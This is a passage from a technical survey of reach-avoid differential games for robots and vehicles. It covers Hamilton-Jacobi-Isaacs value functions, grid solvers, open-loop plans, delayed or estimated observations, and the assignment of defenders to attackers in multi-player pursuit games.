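in which $a$ and $b$ can each be anything from −1 to 1. One can picture $x_1$ as the position of a cart in metres, with both players pushing, and $x_2$ as a clock. The cart starts at 0, the clock starts at −2, and the game lasts 2 seconds. The target is the single point $(0,0)$, so the agent wins only if the cart is at exactly 0 when the clock reads 0.

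The value at the start is zero because, whatever strategy the opponent uses, the agent can cancel its pushes almost perfectly and finish as close to the target as it likes. But the opponent can always prevent an exact hit by reacting to what the agent does in the first instant. If the agent pushes backward, the opponent pushes backward at full strength for the rest of the game; otherwise, the opponent pushes forward at full strength. To cancel a forward push completely, the agent would have to push backward at full strength from the first instant, but then the opponent would push backward too. If the agent does nothing for a millisecond and then pushes backward, the cart ends up one millimetre from the target, and a shorter pause makes the miss smaller but never removes it.

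The old theorem therefore counts this starting state as won, although the agent loses from it. The value is also zero if the clock reads 0 and the cart is at 0 at the start, but then the agent has already won, so the value alone can't distinguish the two cases.

The convexity condition matters for a similar reason. Suppose that the same point is now an obstacle, and that the opponent, who wants the cart to hit it, can push only at −1 or +1. By switching quickly between the two, the opponent can keep the cart as close to 0 as it likes, so the value is zero. But it cannot keep the cart still. The agent does nothing until the cart is slightly off centre, then pushes at full strength away from the centre. The opponent can stop the cart from moving further away but cannot bring it back, so the cart misses the obstacle. If the opponent could also choose values between −1 and +1, it would cancel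 every push and force the collision.

Hirsch and colleagues write that these issues "should not be of immediate concern to the practitioner". This is reasonable, because a value above or below zero identifies the winner even without the two conditions. Numerical solutions don't locate the zero exactly, and engineers tend to act before the value reaches it. The controllers in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, for example, intervene when the computed margin falls to 0.05. One practical lesson is to avoid targets without an interior, such as a single point. The target margin is never negative for such a target, so the value isn't either, and the corrected theorem certifies no state as winning.

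### Committing to a plan in advance

All of this assumes that both players see the joint state exactly and without delay. An agent that cannot observe anything after the start has to use an open-loop plan. In *Efficient Algorithms for Open-Loop Reach-Avoid Games*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues study an attacker who must reach a target without being caught by a defender. The attacker chooses its whole path first, and the defender sees that path before choosing its own. If the attacker can still reach the target, its plan works whatever the defender does. Zhou and colleagues suggest such plans for situations where position updates are hard to get, such as when GPS is unavailable.

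To find a plan for the attacker, the method first computes the shortest time $t(y)$ in which the defender could get close enough to catch an attacker at the point $y$. A path is safe if the attacker gets to each point $y$ on it before $t(y)$. The safe-reachable set contains all points the attacker can reach along safe paths, and the attacker has a winning plan exactly when this set touches the target. The algorithm works outward from the attacker's position on a grid and discards every point the defender can cover first. For two players in a plane, this grid has two dimensions, while the joint state has four.

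Zhou and colleagues score each game by the attacker's arrival time, which is infinite if the attacker never gets through. The four values then have a fixed order:

$$v^-_{\text{open}} \le V^- \le V^+ \le v^+_{\text{open}}.$$

Here $v^+_{\text{open}}$ is the value when the attacker commits first, and $v^-_{\text{open}}$ is the value when the defender does. A successful plan for the attacker therefore proves that the attacker also wins the ordinary game with feedback. The lack of such a plan doesn't prove that the attacker loses, as the windy lane example shows. The same holds for the defender. Its best plan is hard to compute, so Zhou and colleagues use a simpler one in which the defender moves to a well-chosen spot and stays there as an obstacle. From some starting states neither side has a winning plan, so the open-loop analysis can't determine who wins.

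An attacker that occasionally learns the defender's position can follow its plan for a short time, then compute a new one using the latest position. Replanning never loses the guarantee, because the rest of the old plan still works, and it lets the attacker exploit the defender's mistakes. Unlike many replanning methods, this one needs no prediction of what the defender will do.

### Seeing the opponent late

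A delay is less drastic than having no observations at all. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay*, consider defenders who know their own positions but see everyone else's as they were $\tau$ seconds ago. The attackers see everything immediately and know about the delay. With one attacker and one defender in an open plane, the attacker can be sure of reaching a point $x$ before capture if

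$$\frac{\|x_A - x\|}{v_A} - \tau \;\le\; \frac{\|x_D - x\| - r}{v_D},$$

where $x_A$ and $x_D$ are the starting positions, $v_A$ and $v_D$ the top speeds, and $r$ the distance at which the defender captures the attacker. The left-hand side is the attacker's travel time minus a head start of $\tau$. Rearranging the formula shows that the delay has the same effect as reducing the capture distance from $r$ to $r - v_D\tau$.

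If no point that satisfies the inequality lies in the target, the defender can still guarantee capture before the attacker arrives, provided that the defender is faster than the attacker and the capture distance $r$ is larger than $v_A\tau$. A delayed defender can at best reach the place where the attacker was $\tau$ seconds earlier, and by then the attacker may be $v_A\tau$ further on. With a smaller capture distance, the defender could follow the attacker forever without catching it.

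In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, the defender has speed 1, a capture distance of 0.2 and a delay of 0.2, so the delay cancels the capture distance. With best play on both sides, the attacker gets within 1.34 of the target. Without the delay, it would get within about 1.45 by the same formula. If the defender instead always heads for the attacker's last seen position, the attacker gets within 1.26.

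The analysis assumes a constant delay that both sides know. A defender whose delay varies could keep the guarantee by treating all its information as if it had arrived with the longest possible delay, but its winning set would be smaller.

### Hidden speeds

A defender may see every position perfectly and still not know what the attackers can do. In *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), two attackers try to cross a straight line while one defender tries to catch as many as possible. The defender has speed 1 and knows only a lower bound on each attacker's top speed. It can observe the attackers' current speeds, but they may be moving slower than they can.

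Each attacker has a critical speed. If the attacker is faster than this, the defender cannot catch it. If it is slower, a defender that concentrates on it can catch it. Their formula gives a critical speed of 0.6 for an attacker that is 3 metres from the line and 5 metres from a defender standing on the line. Suppose one such attacker is on the defender's left, with a top speed of 0.7, and another is on its right, with a top speed of 0.5. A defender that knew these speeds would ignore the left attacker, which will get through anyway, and catch the right one.

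If the defender knows only that both speeds are at least 0.4, it has to guess which attacker to chase first. Wu and colleagues prove that the better order of capture depends on the hidden speeds exactly when both lower bounds are below the critical speeds, as they are here. Both attackers can move at 0.4, which tells the defender nothing new. Waiting doesn't help, because both critical speeds fall while the defender stands still. If it runs left, the critical speed of the attacker on the right drops below 0.5 after about two-thirds of a second. That attacker can then speed up and escape, and the defender catches neither of them.

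The deception helps the attackers only if a defender with full information could have caught at least one of them. If an attacker moves slowly for too long, the defender may be able to catch both, so Wu and colleagues have the attackers switch to full speed when they get close to that point. They prove that the attackers then risk nothing by deceiving the defender, which gains nothing extra if it guesses correctly and misses a capture if it guesses wrong.

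The defender can still guarantee the capture of one attacker without knowing its speed, as long as that speed is below the critical speed. To do this, the defender commits to that attacker and pursues it as though the attacker's top speed were exactly the critical speed. The defender cannot guarantee the highest possible number of captures this way, because that number depends on the attackers' actual speeds.

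### Acting on an estimate

Robots usually estimate the joint state from noisy sensors. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* explains two ways the guarantee can fail if a controller treats the estimate as the truth. The true state may already be outside the safe set when the estimate reaches the set's edge. The error also changes over time, so a margin that is large enough now may be too small later.

The method in that paper adds the estimator's uncertainty to the state of the game. It enlarges the failure set by $\kappa$ standard deviations of the position error, measured in the direction where the error is largest. It also treats unexpected measurements as the moves of an opponent, who can shift them by up to $\kappa$ standard deviations. At any moment when the computed value certifies the state as safe, the true state is outside the failure set with a probability that, in the plane, is at least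 98.9% for $\kappa = 3$ and 86.5% for $\kappa = 2$. This assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the estimator computes their size correctly.

The bound applies to each moment separately, not to a whole trajectory. In the first simulation, a vehicle tried to avoid a pursuer for five seconds. When the initial uncertainty was smallest, it collided in 2.5% of runs, although the bound on the collision probability at any one moment was 1.1%. The rate over whole runs can be higher because each run contains many moments at which a collision can happen. Errors in the neural network that stored the value function may also have contributed to the collisions.

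The method still collided far less often than a controller that treated the estimate as exact, which collided in 30.4% of the same runs. In a second simulation, a small drone flew past an obstacle in the worst possible wind. It collided in 70.8% of 2,000 runs when its controller treated the estimate as exact, and in none with the new method at $\kappa = 3$. A car driving away from the beacon it used to find its position collided in 61.3% of runs with the first controller and in none with the new method.

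A simpler remedy, a fixed margin large enough for the greatest uncertainty, also prevented every collision for the drone and the car, but it was more intrusive. The car's controller intervened in 49% of time steps with the fixed margin and in 29% with the new method. Against the pursuer, the new method was also very cautious and intervened in at least 91% of runs, partly because the sensor noise was deliberately set high.

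## Computing the winning set of a two-sided game

When an agent faces a single opponent and both see the joint state, the value function $V(x,t)$ is enough to verify the game. Its sign identifies the winner from each state, except where it is zero, and its gradient determines how each side should play. The standard method computes it backward from the deadline, when neither side can change the outcome any more.

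### From one instant to the next

For a single trajectory, the reach-avoid objective follows the recursion $J(t) = \max\{g(t), \min\{J(t+1), l(t)\}\}$. In a game, the score from the next moment on depends on what both sides do now. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $b$ the opponent's, and $f$ the resulting velocity of the joint state. If the opponent may react, then over a short time $\delta$

$$V(x,t) \approx \max\Big\{ g(x,t),\ \min\big\{\, l(x,t),\ \min_a \max_b V\big(x + \delta f(x,a,b,t),\ t+\delta\big) \big\}\Big\}.$$

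This is the dynamic programming principle. The best play from now on is the best first move followed by the best play from wherever that move leads. Fisac and colleagues use an exact version that also accounts for the margins between $t$ and $t+\delta$.

For small $\delta$, the value at the next state is roughly $V + \delta\,(\partial V/\partial t + f \cdot \nabla V)$, where $\nabla V$ is the gradient of $V$ with respect to the state. The actions affect only the last term, so the players' choices come down to one number, the Hamiltonian:

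$$H(x,\nabla V,t) = \min_a \max_b\ f(x,a,b,t)\cdot \nabla V.$$

Putting this into the principle and subtracting $V$ from both sides gives

$$0 = \max\big\{\, g - V,\ \min\{\, l - V,\ \delta\,(\partial V/\partial t + H) \,\}\big\}.$$

The factor $\delta$ can now go. It is positive, and whether the right-hand side is zero depends only on whether each of the three terms is positive, negative or zero. What remains is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) inequality for reach-avoid games:

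$$\max\Big\{ \min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H,\ l - V \Big\},\ g - V \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \max\{l(x,T),\, g(x,T)\}.$$

It has an equals sign, but mathematicians call it a variational inequality because it combines several inequalities in one line.

The Hamiltonian is the rate at which the motion changes $V$ when both sides play optimally. The term $\partial V/\partial t$ is the rate at which $V$ changes at a fixed state, because less time remains or the target and failure sets are moving. Their sum is the total rate of change of $V$ along the trajectory. If the sum is zero, the score will be decided later, and $V$ stays constant until then. If $V = l$, the agent cannot do better than counting its present position as the arrival. If $V = g$, the present failure margin limits the score, and nothing the agent does later can improve it. At least one of these three equalities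 holds at every state and time.

### Kinks, and a game won without a target

A vehicle whose target lies behind an obstacle can pass the obstacle on the left or the right. Where the two routes are equally good, $V$ has a kink, because a small step left and a small step right improve different routes. $V$ has no gradient at a kink, so the HJI inequality is not defined there in the ordinary sense.

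It isn't enough to ignore the kinks and require the inequality everywhere else. Suppose a cart can move along a rail at up to 1 metre per second for a few seconds, with no opponent and no target. The target margin is then positive everywhere, say $l = 1$, and the failure margin can be $g = -10$. The cart always loses, and the true value function is $V = 1$. But the function

$$\min\{\,1,\ 1 + |x| - (T-t)\,\}$$

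also meets the final condition, and it satisfies the HJI inequality wherever it has a gradient. With 3 seconds left it equals −2 at $x = 0$, which would mean that the cart wins a game that has no target.

The definition of a viscosity solution excludes such functions. It sets a condition on every smooth function $\psi$ that touches the candidate at a single state and time. When $\psi$ replaces $V$ in the left-hand side of the HJI inequality, the result must be at least 0 if $\psi$ touches the candidate from above, and at most 0 if it touches from below. The false solution has a kink at $x = 0$, where $\psi = 1 - (T-t)$ touches it from below. This $\psi$ rises at rate 1 in time and is constant in $x$, so $\partial\psi/\partial t + H = 1$. The other term in the minimum, $l - \psi$, equals $T - t$, which is also positive. The left-hand side is therefore positive, and the candidate fails the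 condition.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the value function passes every such test. If it failed one, a player could improve on the value by a definite amount within a short time, which contradicts the dynamic programming principle. An older uniqueness theorem shows that no other function passes them all. The name "viscosity solution" comes from fluid dynamics. Adding a little artificial viscosity to such an equation smooths out the kinks in its solution, and the smoothed solution approaches the viscosity solution as the added viscosity shrinks to zero.

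### How the inequality took its present form

In the usual theory of differential games, a player's score depends on the state at the end of the game. This doesn't suit pursuit, because a pursuer that catches its opponent early and then overshoots would count as having missed. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, solved this by giving the pursuer an extra control, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the velocity of the whole joint state. By setting it to 0 on arrival, the pursuer freezes the game, so the final state still records the capture. They proved that this addition doesn't let the pursuer reach any state it could not have reached anyway. For a game with a target and no failure set, the result is

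$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\{0, H\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

The "target" in their work is usually something to avoid. In air traffic, it contains the joint states in which two aircraft are less than five nautical miles apart, and the pursuer's winning set is the region the other pilot should stay out of. Mitchell and colleagues checked about 1,600 cases from the control centre for northern California and Nevada against precomputed winning sets. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

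An older approach computed the shortest time in which the pursuer could force a capture. This time often jumps at the edge of the winning set, so a grid locates the edge poorly. It is also constant outside the set, so a pilot who is still safe can't use it to decide how to stay safe. The function $V$ avoids both problems because it is continuous and varies on both sides of the edge.

Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, added the failure set. Earlier methods for games with both a target and a failure set had Hamiltonians that jumped, which causes numerical trouble. They kept the freezing control and obtained

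$$\max\Big\{\, g - V,\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\{0, H\} \Big\} = 0,$$

in which both $V$ and the Hamiltonian are continuous. In their example, two airliners with crossing flight plans must each pass through a given window in space and time, despite winds of up to 12 metres per second, without coming too close to each other. They replaced one four-dimensional computation with two two-dimensional ones and compared the resulting sets at every step. The answer assumes that the two aircraft cooperate.

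Freezing works only if the target and the failure set stay still. If the target moves, a state frozen inside it may end up outside, and the final state no longer shows that the target was reached. Fisac and colleagues therefore dropped the freezing control and compared $V$ with the target margin at every moment, which gives the term $l - V$. For fixed sets, their inequality has the same solution as that of Margellos and Lygeros.

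The same inequality also covers other tasks if one changes the final condition. Hirsch and colleagues, whose cart had to be in an interval at some time *or* below 1 at the deadline, give such tasks a third margin $m$ for the state at the deadline. In the signs used here, the final condition becomes

$$V(x,T) = \max\{\, g,\ \min\{l, m\} \,\}.$$

A single computation with this condition correctly classifies the cart's starting state as won. The technical assumptions are also weaker, since the target and failure margins may change over time and only need to be continuous.

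### The grid algorithm

Few games have a value function that anyone can write down as a formula. A grid method stores it as a table instead, with one number for each of a set of regularly spaced states. At the deadline, each entry is $\max\{l, g\}$. The algorithm then repeats three operations for each time step, going backward:

1. Add $\Delta t \cdot H$ to each entry, where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and the differences between neighbouring entries supply the gradient in $H$.
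2. Replace each entry by the minimum of itself and $l$.
3. Replace each entry by the maximum of itself and $g$.

In a simple example, a cart moves on a rail that runs from 0 to 6 metres. The agent can drive it at up to 2 metres per second, and the opponent can push it at up to 1, so the agent can always progress at 1 metre per second or more. The Hamiltonian is $-2|p| + |p| = -|p|$, where $p$ is the slope of $V$. The target is everything up to position 1, so $l = x - 1$. An obstacle surrounds position 4, with $g = 0.5 - |x - 4|$. With grid points 1 metre apart and steps of 1 second, operation 1 amounts to taking the lowest value among a point and its neighbours.

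| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| $g$ | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| $V$, 0 s left | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| $V$, 1 s left | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| $V$, 2 s left | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $V$, 3 s left | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| $V$, 4 s left | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
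| $V$, 5 s left | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With 3 seconds left, the values at positions 0 to 3 are negative, so the agent wins from those positions. More time doesn't help a cart that starts beyond the obstacle. Its value falls to 0.5 and stays there, because every route to the target leads through position 4, where the failure margin is 0.5.

The order of operations 2 and 3 affects the winning set only when the target and failure sets overlap. Taking the maximum with $g$ last makes a state in both sets a failure. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that takes the minimum with $l$ last, so it would count the same state as a success.

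In realistic games, the difficult part is operation 1. At each grid point there are two estimates of the slope along each axis, $p^-$ from the neighbour on one side and $p^+$ from the neighbour on the other, and they disagree at a kink. A common solution is the Lax-Friedrichs formula, which for one axis is

$$\hat H = H\Big(x, \frac{p^- + p^+}{2}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(p^+ - p^-),$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest rate at which $H$ can change with the slope. The second term is a small amount of artificial viscosity, which keeps errors from growing. Fisac and colleagues print a minus sign in front of it. That is right for a calculation that runs forward in time, but it would make this backward one unstable.

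The time step must be short enough that nothing in the game crosses more than about one grid cell per step, so a finer grid also needs more steps. In three dimensions, halving the spacing gives eight times as many states and twice as many steps, or sixteen times the work. To improve accuracy on a given grid, most programs estimate slopes from several neighbours on each side and give little weight to those beyond a kink.

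### Reading a strategy from the table

The table also gives the strategies, because computing $H$ finds the best action for each side. At any state, the agent picks the action that minimises $f\cdot\nabla V$, and the opponent picks the one that maximises it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that choosing an action at a single state is always easier than optimising whole histories of actions, and for many vehicles there is a formula for the choice.

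In Fisac and colleagues' example above, the attacker has speed 2 and the defender moves along a vertical line at speed 3. Suppose at some joint state the gradient of $V$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the attacker's position and $-0.5$ for the defender's. The attacker should move directly against its gradient at full speed, with velocity $(-1.2, -1.6)$. To raise $V$, the defender should move down at full speed. The Hamiltonian is $-2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5 = -0.5$. If the defender stands still instead, $f \cdot \nabla V$ is $-2$, so $V$ falls faster than it would if the defender played optimally, which favors the attacker.

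If the table is exact, this rule is the winning feedback strategy mentioned earlier, for the agent from states inside its winning set and for the opponent from states outside it.

Some practical problems remain. If the agent's action affects the velocity linearly, as a steering rate usually does, the rule nearly always selects the action's maximum or minimum value. Near a kink, a small error in the measured position can switch the command from one extreme to the other. In flat parts of the table, the gradient is zero, so every action looks equally good. For example, with 5 seconds left, the cart at position 2 could wait 3 seconds before moving without losing any value. Waiting is correct in theory but leaves no margin for errors in the model.

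### How accurate the tables are

Measuring the error of a grid method requires a game whose winning set is known exactly. Fisac and colleagues constructed a case without an opponent, in which a vehicle with speed 0.5 has half a unit of time to reach a square target while avoiding a square obstacle. The target moves down at 1.5 and the obstacle at 1, so the vehicle can outrun neither. The vehicle cannot get out of the way in time from a region directly below the obstacle. This region is an equilateral triangle with sides as long as the obstacle's, according to their formula for the slope of its edges.

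They worked out the edge of the exact winning set, placed about 20,000 points on it, and measured how far each was from the edge of the computed set. On grids from 51 to 301 points per axis, the mean error was consistently about a tenth of the grid spacing and the maximum error about half of it. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing.

Mitchell and colleagues provide the best test on a real two-sided game. Two identical vehicles move at constant speed with a limited turning rate, and one tries to get within a fixed distance of the other. They compared the computed winning set with about 240,000 points on its true edge, taken from an exact solution. The average error was less than 3% of a grid cell, and the maximum was about one cell. They warn that the error can have either sign, so the computed set may include states from which the agent actually loses.

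The way a solver treats the edge of the grid can affect the computed winning set more than rounding does. A grid covers a finite box, so the solver needs a rule for the values just outside it. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with a standard library on a four-dimensional pursuit game whose winning set touches the edge of the box. Their set was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller because the two programs used different rules for the values outside the box and different amounts of artificial viscosity. With both settings matched, the sets agreed to within 0.6%. Storing numbers to about 7 digits instead of 16 changed at most 0.1% of the cells.

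Fisac and colleagues' second example is the game between the attacker and the defender. The defender intercepts the attacker by coming within 0.1 of it. The target moves upward, while an obstacle grows downward and slowly closes the gap beneath it. If the defender starts near the bottom, it can block the gap, but the attacker can go over the top. If the defender starts near the top, the attacker can use the gap, but from fewer starting positions, because the gap is closing and the target is moving away.

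The joint state has three variables, two for the attacker and one for the defender. Fisac and colleagues' method computed the winning set in about 3 minutes on a laptop, on a grid of $51^3$ states. The earlier method, which included time as a fourth variable, took about 1 hour and 50 minutes on a grid of $45^4$ states and gave nearly the same set. The newer method was therefore about 37 times faster, though Fisac and colleagues describe the difference as two orders of magnitude. Most of the speedup comes from the smaller grid, since the four-dimensional grid has 31 times as many states.

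### How the cost grows

Each additional variable multiplies the size of the table by the number of points per axis. The sizes below are for a table that stores a single moment in time, with 51 points per axis and 4 bytes per number.

| Variables | Example | States | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attacker in a plane, defender on a line | 132,651 | 0.5 MB |
| 4 | Two players in a plane | 6.8 million | 27 MB |
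| 5 | One car | 345 million | 1.4 GB |
| 6 | Three players in a plane | 18 billion | 70 GB |
| 10 | Two cars | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ | 480 million GB |
| 12 | Two cars and a pedestrian | $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.2 trillion GB |

Using relative positions can reduce the number of variables, as in the game with the suicidal pedestrian. It cuts Mitchell and colleagues' game of two identical vehicles from six variables to three. This doesn't work for the T-intersection in the last row, where the road stays fixed while both cars move.

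In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues described games with up to three variables as quick enough to explore interactively, and those with four or five as slow but feasible. Their MATLAB toolbox stored many intermediate tables as large as the value function. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of these tables by finishing the calculation for one state before moving to the next. The program handles six variables, which Bui and colleagues consider the practical limit on a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. With six variables, a single table with 44 points per axis takes 29 gigabytes.

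Other programs run on graphics processors, which can update many states at once. *LevelSetPy* (2025) does this in Python. Weekly and Bayen's recent solver also uses a graphics processor, and it is fast enough to run while a robot is moving. On one workstation card, it solves Mitchell and colleagues' game of two identical vehicles in 9 milliseconds on a $51^3$ grid. A four-dimensional pursuit game takes 16 milliseconds on a $31^4$ grid and 0.22 seconds on a $51^4$ grid, where the standard library takes 3.9 seconds on the same card. On a small computer of the kind robots carry, the three-dimensional game takes 29 milliseconds.

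At these speeds, a robot could compute a new table several times a second instead of relying on one computed before the mission, whose assumptions about wind or friction may no longer hold. Weekly and Bayen have not yet tested a safety filter that does this under changing conditions, and they name this as the next experiment.

Faster hardware reduces computing time much more than it raises the number of variables a solver can handle. Fisac and colleagues' solver took 3 minutes on one game, and Weekly and Bayen's took 9 milliseconds on a different game with a grid of the same size. This suggests a speed-up of about 20,000 times, though the comparison is rough because the games differ. At 51 points per axis, that speed-up allows about two and a half extra variables. Weekly and Bayen put the limit of their own solver at four variables and recommend other methods above that.

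A coarser grid doesn't help with the larger games either. With ten points per axis, the table for two cars would shrink to 40 gigabytes, which a large computer can hold. But on 100 metres of road the points would be 11 metres apart, so a whole car would fit between two neighbouring points.

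## Reducing many players to small games

A game in the plane with four attackers and four defenders has sixteen position variables. A grid with 45 points per axis would need about $3 \times 10^{26}$ states, and grid solvers stop being practical at six or seven variables. The usual remedy is to solve games that are small enough for a grid or a formula, then combine the results in a way that preserves the guarantees. How to combine them depends on whether the players form two opposing teams or have separate targets.

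### Matching defenders to attackers

In a team game, the attackers try to reach a target, and the defenders try to catch them first or hold them off forever. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes* (Chen, Zhou and Tomlin, 2016) starts with the game between one attacker and one defender, which has only four variables. If all attackers share one top speed and all defenders share another, a single grid covers every pair. Looking up a pair's positions in the grid shows which player wins.

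The results form a graph, with a line between a defender and an attacker wherever the defender wins. A matching is a set of lines in which no player appears twice. Fast standard algorithms can find a maximum matching, which has as many lines as possible. Each matched defender then plays its winning strategy against its attacker and ignores the other players. A matching with $m$ lines therefore guarantees that at least $m$ attackers never reach the target.

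Suppose three defenders face three attackers. D1 can stop A1 or A2, while D2 and D3 can stop only A2. A maximum matching pairs D1 with A1, and D2 or D3 with A2, so the defenders are guaranteed to stop two attackers. If D1 went after A2 instead, perhaps because A2 is closer, D2 and D3 could not stop either of the other attackers, and the guarantee would drop to one.

The number of attackers the defenders are guaranteed to stop can rise during the game. It can't fall as long as each matched defender plays its winning strategy, because each can still beat its attacker and the old matching remains available. Chen, Zhou and Tomlin recomputed the matching every 0.005 seconds in a simulated game of four against four. The attackers took the shortest route to the target, which wasn't their best strategy, and after 0.4 seconds the matching had grown from three pairs to four.

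Computing on the four-variable grid took about half an hour on a laptop. Chen, Zhou and Tomlin also offer a test that needs less computation, called path defence, for defenders at least as fast as the attackers. The defender guards a path that separates the attacker from the target and is the shortest path between two points on the edge of the playing area. The attacker's image is the point on this path that is as far from one end of the path as the attacker is. The image never moves faster than the attacker, so once the defender is within capture distance of the image, it can stay within that distance. If the attacker reaches the path, it is at the same point as its image, so the defender catches it.

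Path defence needs only two-dimensional computations. With 30 candidate paths, these took under five seconds for one attacker position and found over 95% of the area found with 937 paths. The test is conservative because a defender may be able to win without guarding any such path. In one example with four players on each side, the full grid gave a matching of four pairs, while path defence gave three.

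Even with exact results for every pair, the matching gives only a lower bound on what the defenders can achieve, because the graph of pairs leaves out one defender catching several attackers in turn and several defenders cooperating against one attacker. In the game with three attackers, A3 can beat each defender separately, but the defenders might still stop all three attackers. D1 might catch A1 and still be in time for A2, which would free D2 and D3 to close in on A3 from two sides.

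### One defender against two attackers

Hu, Bui and Chen (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games*, solve the six-variable game in which one defender faces two attackers. The attackers win if at least one of them reaches the target. Their defeat is harder to define because the defender usually catches them one after the other. Hu and colleagues count the game as lost for the attackers once the defender has caught one of them and can win the one-on-one game against the other from their current positions. The four-variable grid identifies these positions. The method for the courier robot likewise limited the collection point to states from which the robot could still guarantee the delivery.

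The six-variable computation, with 30 points per axis, took about an hour and a half and 20 gigabytes of memory. Its result is exact apart from grid error. To assign attackers in larger games, Hu and colleagues use an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Let $e_{ij}$ be 1 if defender $j$ takes on attacker $i$, and 0 otherwise. The program is

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,j} e_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i e_{ij} \le 2 \ \text{ for each } j, \qquad \sum_j e_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{ for each } i.$$

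Each defender takes at most two attackers, and each attacker gets at most one defender. Further constraints keep a defender from taking any attacker it can't stop one-on-one, or any pair of attackers if it can't stop both. The defenders solve the program again at each time step.

Hu and colleagues compared this with pairwise matching in three simulated games, where the defenders were 1.5 times as fast as the attackers.

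| Attackers | Defenders | Caught with pairwise matching | Caught with the integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

In the first game, the defender under pairwise matching pursued one attacker with the strategy that was best against that attacker alone. The defender caught that attacker after 0.785 seconds but was then too badly placed to stop the other. With the six-variable solution, the defender caught one attacker after 0.475 seconds and the other after 0.690 seconds.

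The attackers in these games took the shortest path to the target instead of playing optimally, so the numbers in the table are higher than the guarantees. Two defenders can have at most four attackers assigned between them at once, so in the game against six, the other two captures were not guaranteed at the start.

### Winning regions from geometry

Players have simple motion if they can change direction instantly and are limited only by a top speed. Their fastest route between two points is a straight line, so the game can often be solved geometrically, without a grid. The winner then depends on which points each player can reach first.

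Suppose that an attacker at $(0,4)$ and a defender at $(3,1)$ are equally fast, that capture requires contact, and that the target is part of the line $y = 0$. The attacker reaches the point $(x, 0)$ first if

$$x^2 + 16 < (x-3)^2 + 1, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad x < -1.$$

The points equally far from both players form the line $y = x + 1$, which meets $y = 0$ at $x = -1$. If the target includes a point with $x$ below −1, the attacker wins by running straight to it. Otherwise the defender wins by mirroring the attacker across the line, moving with velocity $(b, a)$ whenever the attacker moves with velocity $(a, b)$. The attacker then cannot reach the line without running into the defender.

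If a second defender starts at $(-3, 1)$, then by symmetry the attacker reaches a point on the target line before this defender only if $x > 1$. No point satisfies both conditions, and if both defenders use their mirror strategies, the attacker can never reach the line $y = 0$, although it could get past either defender alone.

Yan, Shi and Zhong (2019), in *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers*, derive formulas for any group of defenders against one attacker. Their game takes place in a bounded convex area with a straight target line. The defenders are faster than the attackers and, as in the mirror strategy, may react to the attackers' current velocities. If $\alpha < 1$ is the attacker's speed divided by the defender's, the points that the attacker reaches first lie inside an Apollonius circle, with

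$$\text{centre } \frac{x_A - \alpha^2 x_D}{1-\alpha^2} \qquad \text{and radius } \frac{\alpha\,\|x_A - x_D\|}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

If the attacker in the example has half the defender's speed, the circle has centre $(-1, 5)$ and radius 2.83. Its lowest point is 2.17 above the target line, so one defender can guard the whole line. By the same formula, the attacker would need at least 79% of the defender's speed to reach the line. Against several defenders, the attacker can reach a point first only if it lies inside all their circles.

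Yan, Shi and Zhong check every possible group of defenders against every attacker, then use an integer program to assign separate groups to as many attackers as possible. For simple motion, each group's winning region is exact, but the assignment gives only a lower bound on how many attackers the defenders can stop, since a defender might catch one attacker and then help against another. Zhao and colleagues use essentially the same kind of matching for defenders who see the attackers late, with a different test for who can stop whom.

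With $N$ defenders there are $2^N - 1$ possible groups, but most are unnecessary. *Geometric Coherence via Weighted Matching for 3D Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games* (Vijay, 2026) reports that earlier work proved a group never needs more than three defenders to protect the ground against an attacker in three-dimensional space. For ten defenders, this leaves 175 groups to check instead of 1,023. The earlier work matches single defenders first, then pairs of the remaining ones, and finally groups of three. This order guarantees at least a third of the largest possible number of captures in one assignment.

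Several assignments may offer the same number of captures, and an algorithm that only counts captures may send a defender on the left after an attacker on the right and a defender on the right after an attacker on the left. Vijay's method breaks these ties by choosing the assignment that intercepts the attackers highest above the ground. In 35 simulated games of three defenders against ten attackers, it caught 3.91 attackers on average, compared with 3.20 without the tie-break. However, a simple rule that sends each free defender to the nearest attacker it can stop alone caught 3.86, and the main advantage of Vijay's method over this rule was smoother flight paths.

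### Obstacles and inertia

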